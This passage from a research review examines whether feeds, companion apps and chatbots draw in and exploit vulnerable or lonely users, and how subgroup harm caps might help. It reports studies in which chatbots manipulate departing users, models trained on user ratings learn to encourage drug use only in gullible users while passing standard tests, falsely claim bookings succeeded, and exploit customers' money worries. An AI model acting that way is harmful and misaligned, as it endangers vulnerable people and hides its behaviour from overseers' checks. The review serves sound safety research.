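| Sock-puppet audit | No, since no person is involved | Yes | Artificial behaviour, and results that soon date |

Together, these studies support the view that feeds give people more of whatever holds their attention, and that some vulnerable people receive more distressing material because it holds their attention for longer. The audit shows that feeds respond to attention, since its accounts did not belong to people with an illness and their feeds still filled with this material. The donated records and Meta's study show that vulnerable users receive more of it. The evidence that it holds their attention for longer comes mostly from interviews and the finding about likes, since nobody has published a comparison of how long people with and without eating disorders watch the same videos.

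The amplification paradox shows that scripted accounts can exaggerate what ordinary users see. That criticism does not apply to the donated records, which list what TikTok showed real people.

There is no proof that TikTok's system recognises vulnerability, and Jamie and colleagues cite an earlier audit that suggests it may not. Accounts registered to under-18s saw harmful content at almost the same rate as adult accounts, so the feed barely responded to age even though TikTok had each account's stated age.

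Whether an optimizer responds to attention or to vulnerability matters less to the person watching than to anyone classifying the cause. If it shows patients more dieting videos because they watch longer, that is learned targeting in effect, even though it would do the same to a healthy dietitian who watched just as long. A stronger kind of learned targeting would single out the patient but not the dietitian. Researchers would have to compare people with the same watch time to detect it.

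Kruger and colleagues suggest collecting records from new TikTok users. If researchers screened these users for eating disorders on their first day, they could see whether the feeds of ill and healthy users start out alike and diverge only after their viewing habits do. If the feeds diverged before viewing habits did, the system would have to be using something else, such as users' searches or the accounts they follow.

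## Companion apps and chatbots: whether lonely users are drawn in and held

Unlike a feed, a chatbot offers a lonely person conversation. Companies sell companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, as friends, partners or confidants, and some people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT the same way. Critics fear that these products attract lonely people, keep them talking and leave them lonelier.

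That fear combines four claims: that users are lonelier than other people, that the loneliest use chatbots most, that the products use tactics to keep them from leaving, and that use makes them worse off. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an app might attract lonely people and do them good, or it might use the same tactics on everyone.

### Are companion users lonelier than other people?

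Companion apps are so widely used that their users cannot all be unusual. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a review by Harvard Business School researcher De Freitas (2026), reports 28 million active users for Character.ai, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. It also cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily.

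If 72% of teenagers have tried a companion app, the share of lonely teenagers in that group can be at most 1.4 times the share among all teenagers (1 divided by 0.72), even if every lonely teenager has tried one. The ratio could be much higher among daily users. If a third of all teenagers were lonely and every daily user was lonely, it would be 3. Researchers are therefore more likely to find a large difference in loneliness among heavy users than among everyone who has tried an app.

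People who seek out companion chatbots mention loneliness and a wish for connection, according to earlier research cited by Guingrich and Graziano (2025) in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Many people who never use one are lonely too, so measuring any difference in loneliness requires giving the same questionnaire to users and similar non-users. Good comparisons of this kind are scarce. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, attribute the small number of studies on actual users to limited access to the apps' data.

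Many researchers recruit from online communities instead. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), which recruited from Reddit, warns that this probably over-represents people already invested in their companions and happy to discuss them in public. Loneliness estimates from such a sample could be too high if the loneliest users are the most invested, or too low if they keep their use private.

Evidence on how close users feel to their companions is also ambiguous. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika may create unusually strong bonds, or it may attract people whose bonds with others are weak.

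### Do lonelier people use chatbots more?

The largest study of heavy use is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. It examined Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, defined as anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. To protect privacy, they used a language model instead of human readers to check the conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness, requests for support and pet names.

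Heavy users' conversations contained all of these cues more often, and some of them more than twice as often. But a person can evidently talk to ChatGPT a great deal without treating it as a companion. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, the majority showed most cues in less than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed a given cue regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

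The two groups also gave similar answers to a survey with 4,076 replies. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. Neither the survey nor the cues are a substitute for a loneliness questionnaire, and someone can be very lonely without mentioning it to a chatbot.

A linked trial did use a questionnaire. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 981 adults a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who socialized less at the start used it slightly more, but the correlation (−0.09) accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use. Lonelier participants also tended to show more emotional cues in their conversations.

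The trial was unlikely to find a stronger link because participants received $100 for completing it and most did about the minimum, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day. People who open an app at midnight because they have nobody to call might differ from other users much more than the trial could show.

Together, the platform data and the trial provide unusually clear evidence of self-selection. On the platform, where users chose between voice and text, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations. Those logs alone can't show whether voice made people emotional, but the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, and the voice users showed no clear increase in emotional cues. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversation choose voice. Their data are from late 2024 and concern a general chatbot, so the pattern could differ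 on today's companion apps.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

A company that earns money from engagement has a reason to delay a user who is about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now."

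The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and looked for six manipulative tactics. These were suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to need the user, demanding an answer, ignoring the user's goodbye, and describing physically stopping the user from going.

The October 2025 version of the paper reports manipulation in 37.4% of replies, while another version gives 43%. The 37.4% is an average across five apps: Chai (13.5%), Character.ai (26.5%), Replika (31%), Talkie (57%) and PolyBuzz (59%). It excludes Flourish, an app designed for well-being, which produced no manipulative replies. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31%.

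Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* reports that between 11% and 20% of real users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set. If the apps manipulate 37% of those users, they do so in roughly 4% to 7% of departures. But people say goodbye far more often after long conversations, so even an app that treats everyone alike will most often manipulate those who talk longest.

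To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a purpose-built companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random, and the person could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

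| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

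The widely quoted figure of "up to 14x" refers to the increase in messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The ratio is so large because people who got a neutral farewell hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 82 seconds.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint worked by making them curious, and anger helped to explain why people answered the other replies. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many remained polite, including one who reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

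The hint was the most effective tactic and also carried the least risk for the company. Grabbing the user's arm or pleading with them made people much more inclined to quit, but the hint did not. A company that optimized for time spent and also watched for cancellations would therefore have a reason to drop the grabbing and pleading and keep the hint. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research, curiosity has less effect when people recognize the reply as manipulative.

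These results show that apps use tactics that keep people engaged, but not that the tactics focus on lonely users, because the experiments sampled general adults and did not report results by loneliness. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

The tactics might still work better on lonely people. De Freitas argues in the 2026 review that a chatbot's displays of distress appeal to people's wish to care for others, and suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially susceptible. The experiment gives this idea little support so far, since guilt explained none of the effect and claiming to need the user was one of the weakest tactics. But people feel little obligation to a chatbot they started using 15 minutes earlier, so the result could differ for someone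 who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

An audit could check whether apps treat lonely users differently. Researchers could send one app 400 farewells, half from scripted users who have mentioned dinner with friends and half from scripted users who have mentioned having nobody to talk to. If about a third of the replies were manipulative overall, a gap of ten percentage points between the two groups would be hard to explain by chance.

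The farewell study also does not establish why the chatbots behave this way. Developers may have instructed them to discourage people from leaving, or the behavior may have emerged from training on users' reactions. Such instructions would be a deliberate choice, though not necessarily one aimed at lonely people.

### Who keeps using a companion

Guingrich and Graziano tested whether people who had not chosen to use a companion app would form a habit of using it. They randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 completed the study. Four weeks later they asked who had continued. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 14 had used Replika again (22%), including six who were still using it, and 40 had kept playing the word games (62%).

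For most people in this trial, then, Replika was less habit-forming than a crossword. But people who download a companion app are self-selected. De Freitas and colleagues note that users of such apps have very long sessions, but that many leave over time. If most people leave, the few who remain will be those with the strongest reasons to stay, whatever the app does to keep them. Researchers would need far more than 14 continuing users to find out whether loneliness is one of those reasons.

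In the trial, participants who scored high on the UCLA Loneliness Scale were no more likely than others to see Replika as humanlike (the correlation was 0.03), but those who said at the start that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now" were considerably more likely to see it that way (0.40). Long-term loneliness can make people withdraw from company instead of seeking it. If a companion's appeal depends on wanting contact at that moment, a study that sorts users only by their general loneliness could miss the people most drawn to the companion.

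### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

People often feel better right after talking to a companion chatbot. De Freitas's review describes experiments in which a session relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Over a week of daily use, each session brought relief again, but the relief did not build up.

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested whether daily conversations help for longer. They assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Texting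 the chatbot did no better than keeping the journal.

The comparison slightly favoured the human partners. De Freitas points out that the students had briefly met these partners in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. But the researchers designed Sam to be as supportive as possible, not to maximize engagement, so a commercial app might do worse.

The result matters most for people who could be talking to someone else. Folk, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that choosing the chatbot over a person is a trade-off, because the person would have been more rewarding. A student who texts Sam instead of a classmate misses the benefit of texting the classmate. Someone with no classmate to text does no worse than they would with the journal, but gains nothing lasting.

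The Replika trial found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the chatbot and word-game groups. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company than the word-game group after one week and after two, but not at the end. The trial was large enough to detect a moderate effect reliably but could easily have missed a small one.

Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether Replika affected vulnerable people more. They used five measures, including loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions, to divide the 78 people in the chatbot group into 31 who were more vulnerable and 47 who were less vulnerable. Both subgroups reported similar effects on their social lives.

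This is only slightly reassuring. The groups were so small that the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for a study of this kind. It also relied on people's own judgement of how much Replika had affected their relationships, and loneliness was only one of five components of the definition of vulnerability.

### Why time spent cannot settle the cause

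Fang and colleagues' trial is the natural one for critics of chatbots to cite. By the end of the four weeks, participants who had spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialized less, depended on the chatbot more and showed more signs of problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' scores at the start. Guingrich and Graziano describe the effects as small.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They did not randomize how long people talked, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation, even though the trial was randomized.

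Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start does not settle whether heavy chatbot use makes them lonelier, because their lives change during a month. Suppose 100 people begin equally lonely, and ten of them go through a break-up in the second week. Those ten become lonelier and talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day instead of five. The heaviest users will finish the month lonelier than everyone else, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Folk gave 404 Media a similar warning about research in which chatbot use and loneliness each predicted the other. He thought the pattern suggested a negative feedback loop, but said other changes in people's lives could be causing both.

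A chatbot can also appear helpful because of how its users are compared. Fang and colleagues found that, among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those assigned to either voice were less lonely than those assigned to text. But the assignment affected time spent, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. A comparison at six minutes a day therefore matches an unusually heavy text user with a typical user of the engaging voice, who may have been less lonely for reasons unrelated to the voice.

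Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but everybody in the trial had a chatbot, so the fall could reflect the time of year as easily as any benefit from ChatGPT. People who begin with extreme scores also tend to have less extreme ones later, a pattern called regression to the mean. Someone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually lonely week will probably score lower a month later with or without an app. A study that recruited only lonely users and had no comparison group would almost certainly show an improvement.

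### What results by starting loneliness would add

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of AI companion users, cites research in which chatbots comforted isolated people and other research in which heavy, dependent use worsened loneliness, particularly among those with little human support. If both findings are right, an average across all users could hide serious harm to some of them.

Suppose a trial randomly gives a companion app to half of its 400 participants, 100 of whom are lonely at the start. The trial measures loneliness on the UCLA scale, where a higher score means more loneliness.

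| Participants | Average before | After, without the app | After, with the app | Effect of the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lonely | 55 | 51 | 54 | +3 |
| 300 others | 35 | 36 | 35 | −1 |

The app held back lonely users' recovery, but only a comparison with lonely people who did not get the app shows this. The average effect is exactly zero, since three points for 100 people cancel out one point for 300, so a report that gave only the average would make the app look harmless. A company that looked only at its own lonely users would see their scores fall from 55 to 54 and conclude that the app was helping them.

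Detecting such a pattern takes a large trial. If individual changes in loneliness had a standard deviation of ten points, researchers would need about 1,000 participants to distinguish the two effects reliably, or about 800 if they made sure half were lonely. A trial of that size is feasible, since Fang and colleagues' trial had 981 participants.

Their trial did report some results by participants' condition at the start. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones reduced socializing among people who already socialized little. The engaging voice, compared with text, reduced emotional dependence among people who were already dependent. But the researchers did not measure dependence until after a week of use, when the chatbot could already have affected it. These results also compare one kind of chatbot use with another, so they cannot show whether these people would have been better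 off not using a chatbot.

A trial that grouped people by how lonely they were at the start could also test whether an app's tactics work better on lonely people. Researchers could switch off the manipulative farewells for a random half of users and compare how much time each half spent on the app. If the farewells added two minutes a day for most people but nine for lonely ones, lonely users would show the higher uplift that learned targeting depends on.

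## Whether a language model learns to single out vulnerable users on its own

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a companion app's behaviour comes from its instructions or from training on users' reactions, but researchers can run such training themselves to see what it does. In November 2024, Williams and colleagues published the first demonstration that a language model can learn to target vulnerable users without being told to.

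Companies have long trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. When the ratings come from users, the model can adapt its reply to the information each user has given.

### The experiment

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already received safety training. They tested it in four settings, one of which resembled therapy. In that setting, a simulated user describes struggling with one of 12 problems, such as gambling, drinking or anger, and the chatbot sends a single reply. The chatbot also receives notes on the user's history and character, which stand in for the memory that commercial chatbots keep.

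A copy of Llama played each user and rated the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones. Then they collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

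Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that they rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged wishes that would harm them. The other users preferred sound advice. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

When every user was gameable, the chatbot learned within a few rounds of training to encourage drug use, theft and violence. When only 2% were gameable, it learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' summary for the forum LessWrong, adds that gameable users fared about equally badly whatever their share of all users. It suggests that the number of gameable examples matters more than the percentage, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part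 of its training data.

In one comparison, the researchers gave a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users the same message twice, with different notes about the man who sent it. He had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take a small hit to get through the week. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it praised his three days clean and challenged his belief that he needed the drug.

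When the researchers also asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence of anything like intent.

### Why average scores hardly move

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, and 20 of them are gameable. The gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while the other 980 rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

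| What the chatbot does | Rating from gameable users | Rating from the others | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Training favours the last row because it has the highest average. As with the uplift rule for promotions, the special treatment goes to the people whose response it changes most. But the company would see only what looks like a small improvement, from 7.92 to 8.02. If it checked a random sample of replies for harm, it would find a problem in at most 2%.

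Standard tests are even less likely to reveal the change, because they include no gameable users. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. One checks whether a chatbot changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user likes it. They also measured how often the chatbot completes unfinished sentences with abusive text. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training.

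Targeting explains only part of this failure, because training often had little effect on the scores even when all the users were gameable. A chatbot that encourages a relapse may not give in to users on quiz questions.

A developer could instead run the tests with real users' notes included. According to the LessWrong summary, this would be cheap enough to do regularly and would probably detect some, but not all, of the harmful behaviour. Outside auditors would need access to those notes to do the same.

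### The attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

They also had a second model look for harmful conversations and remove them from the training data. This reduced harm in some settings but caused a subtler problem in one, where the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Ordinary training on feedback had taught the chatbot to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

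The filter failed in the booking setting because it missed the subtler manipulation. In the therapy setting, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers suspect that the chatbot extrapolated from the remaining borderline conversations, where slightly worse advice earned slightly better ratings. If so, removing every harmful example would not be enough to prevent the harmful behavior.

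### Objections to the experiment

The most obvious objection is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues instructed the gameable ones to reward harmful encouragement, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, not how many there are. They reply that a small minority is enough to produce the effect, and that people often reward validation or judge advice before its consequences appear. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive at most, since few companies disclose how they train their models.

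Another objection is that the notes gave the answer away by describing gameable users as gullible. The researchers checked this with four variations, in which half of the users were gameable:

| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear hints in their message, with no notes | The chatbot learned to target them faster than with the original notes |
| Faint hints in their message, with no notes | It struggled with one exchange but succeeded with two |
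| Nothing at the start, only their later replies | It gave harmful responses to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others |
| A liking for red instead of blue, mentioned in the notes | It learned faster than with the original notes |

The favourite-colour result is the most striking because liking red has nothing to do with vulnerability. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed the chatbot's learning by making it more careful.

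The check is less reassuring when gameable users are a small minority. If the 75% and 20% rates held when only 2% of users were gameable, about 13 in every 14 people who received harmful responses would be ordinary users. The researchers expect the rates to change with the share of gameable users, since encouraging an unknown user is less likely to be rewarded when that share is small.

Training on feedback also made Google's Gemma-2 models harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to models as small as Llama, which has 8 billion. But the researchers reported this for harmful behaviour in general, not for targeting a 2% minority of users. All of these models are also far weaker than those that companies offer in 2026.

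The conversations were also short, with one exchange in the therapy setting and two in some others. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but this became unstable and did not increase the harm much. Longer conversations could give a chatbot more clues about a person and more time to do damage. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots on simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. Risk typically built up over several exchanges and depended on the user's vulnerability and what they wanted from the conversation.

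### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It had trained the updated model partly on users' ratings, and it started to reverse the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

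OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The ratings seem to have contributed, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect.

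As in the experiment, the usual checks missed the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and it promised to add one that did.

The episode is evidence that training on real feedback can make a chatbot worse in ways that please users. It doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable people, because OpenAI described a general change and published no separate results for them. The company did find that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

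### What real users reward

Meta's researchers ran a more controlled test on the company's chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models partly on a prediction of whether a user would respond to a message with a heart. They then randomly assigned users to an ordinary model or to one of two models that gave this prediction different weights.

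Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. Users give hearts to only about one message in 1,000, so the larger increase is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The higher weight also lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16%. Among the most common uses, the biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Lonely people may be more likely to use a chatbot in these ways, but Han and colleagues did not measure users' vulnerability.

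The training also taught the models to say goodbye too early and ask about half as many follow-up questions, because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. What a chatbot learns to exploit therefore depends on which reaction the company measures. Training for approval pushed these models toward ending conversations, whereas some companion apps try to delay a user's departure.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real users' conversations with Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. Claude is made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with these risks received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

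Ratings were well below average when users had already acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgements, often because the users expressed regret. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they had not noticed. Ratings would therefore give a company some warning about harms that users recognize, but training on them would encourage the model to cause harms that users don't recognize.

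These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Developers also do not have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores replies for use in training and was trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how many were problematic, so it neither reproduced nor corrected users' apparent preference for such replies.

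In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. That is well below the 2% in the experiment, and not all of these users would reward harmful advice. Still, a million conversations would include more than 3,000 of this kind, which could be enough for a model to learn to single out such users if the number of examples matters more than the percentage.

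Another study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than critics often assume. In three collections of human judgements about pairs of chatbot replies, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and when they did, agreement was often justified.

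The collections differed most where agreement was unjustified. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable reply had a 23-percentage-point advantage on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on replies to their own questions, but a 2-point disadvantage in a collection designed to represent diverse values. Chatbot Arena is closer to ordinary user feedback, so its result offers some support for the assumption behind the 2024 experiment.

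### When the model cannot tell users apart

A chatbot can target gameable users only if it can identify them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot can't identify them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0% to 50%.

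The researchers then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. That figure hardly changed after training without validation-seekers, but it rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in validation-seekers' share of the training users.

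The model became more likely to side with everyone. The increase was about 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, compared with 13 for those who made no request. The model could still distinguish the two groups of posters as well as before.

When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it instead mostly learned to target those who wanted validation. It sided with at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters who were at fault. This is consistent with the 2024 experiment, where the model could identify gameable users from the notes or the conversation.

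A change to the earlier example shows why a model might side with everyone. Suppose a quarter of users are gameable, and the others only slightly prefer honest advice, rating it 8 and encouragement 7. If the chatbot cannot tell users apart, honest advice averages 7 and encouragement averages 7.5. Training would then favour encouraging everyone, and the concentration ratio would be 1 even though gameable users caused the change.

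Zhang and colleagues found that standard tests of sycophancy and empathy also failed to detect this change. They then compared six publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy with the versions from before that training. Five of the six sided more often than their earlier versions with posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Other differences in training could explain this, and the researchers had predicted the result for two of the models in advance but were right about only one. Wanting validation is also not the same as being vulnerable, though a person in distress may want it badly.

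Commercial chatbots probably fall between these two cases, because they have some information about many users but seldom about what each one wants. More personal information can make them more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised unjustified agreement by about seven percentage points.

### Models that exploit vulnerability without training on feedback

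Recent models can use a person's vulnerability against them even without training on that person's reactions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, had 15 models play customer-service assistants. The researchers first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. One model had always advised an airline customer to take a $420 refund instead of a $150 voucher. After the instruction, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's lack of money as a reason.

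To separate targeting from ordinary sales talk, each customer's message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was tight or not an issue. Across the nine models with publicly available weights, a plain instruction to promote an option led to more frequent exploitation of the customer's situation. The increase was about ten percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those with plenty, and seven points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, which is slight evidence against the idea that such models single out lonely people.

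Twelve of the 15 models exploited users' distress or financial strain. The company had chosen the goal, but the plain instruction did not mention vulnerability, so the models found this tactic themselves. The result therefore falls between deliberate and learned targeting. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, by contrast, promoted the company's option in about 2% of its replies or fewer, even when the instruction offered it points for success.

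## Writing limits on harm to a subgroup into the objective

A system trained only on ratings or revenue can raise its score by exploiting 2% of its users, while average harm across all users barely changes. A subgroup constraint is meant to prevent this. Engagement remains the goal, but the system may not cause more than a set amount of harm within any named group of users.

### The constrained objective

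The system's task is then to

*maximize E[engagement] subject to H_g ≤ ε for every group g*

Here *E[engagement]* is expected engagement across all users, *H_g* is the measured harm in group *g*, such as the share of its members the system harms, and *ε* is the cap. The groups might be people with a gambling disorder, people with an eating disorder, and everyone else.

With an ordinary penalty, somebody has to decide in advance how many minutes of viewing would justify one relapse. With a constraint, they decide how much harm is tolerable, and the algorithm works out the price. The usual way to do this is to maximize

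*E[engagement] − Σ λ_g (H_g − ε)*

where the sum runs over the groups. The multiplier *λ_g* is the engagement the system will give up for each unit of harm it avoids in group *g*. Training alternates between improving the system at the current prices and adjusting the prices to the harm that results:

*new λ_g = λ_g + η (H_g − ε), or zero if that is negative*

The penalty weight on harm rises while harm exceeds the cap and falls while harm is below it. The step size *η* controls how fast the weight changes.

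In the earlier promotion example, the company made $50 on each of 20 vulnerable customers and lost $2 on each ordinary one. Suppose every offer harms the vulnerable customer who receives it, the cap is 5%, and the algorithm sets a price per person harmed with a step size of $20.

| Round | Price | Vulnerable customers who get the offer | Harm in the group | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 20 | 100% | $19 |
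| 2 | $19 | 20 | 100% | $38 |
| 3 | $38 | 20 | 100% | $57 |
| 4 | $57 | 0 | 0% | $56 |

Once the price passes $50, the offers stop. The algorithm found this price without anyone calculating it, but only after three rounds of harm. A company could avoid that harm by starting with a high price and letting it fall.

The price then drops by $1 a round until it reaches $49, when all 20 customers get the offer again and the price jumps to $68. In the long run, offers go out in one round out of 20, so harm averages 5%, which meets the cap. But the harm comes in bursts. Real customers differ in how profitable they are, which would smooth out these swings.

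Researchers already train chatbots this way. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of replies separately, and trained a separate model to predict each judgement. They then alternated between updating the chatbot and updating a single multiplier. After three rounds, human evaluators found the chatbot both more helpful and less harmful. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rule to adjust the multiplier.

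*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead. A fixed penalty is simpler, but it has to be high enough from the start. In the promotion example, a fixed penalty of $40 would have left all 20 offers profitable.

### Why a limit on average harm fails

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to be harmless. Because that is hard to guarantee in training, they limited average harm instead. An average limit can leave a small group unprotected.

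Suppose an app has 10,000 users, 200 of whom are vulnerable. It harms 100 of the vulnerable users and nobody else.

| Limit | Measured harm | Cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | 1% | 2% | Passes |
| Within the vulnerable group | 50% | 2% | Fails |

The app could harm all 200 vulnerable users and still meet the average cap. To limit harm in this group to 2% using only an average cap, the company would need to set it at 0.04%, or four people in 10,000. That cap would also allow almost no minor harms among the other 9,800 users.

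Averages can hide even more harm when very safe replies count as negative harm. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, any reply with a harm score above zero is unsafe, and a chatbot gives one reply that scores −10 and another that scores 5. The average is −2.5, so the chatbot passes despite the unsafe reply.

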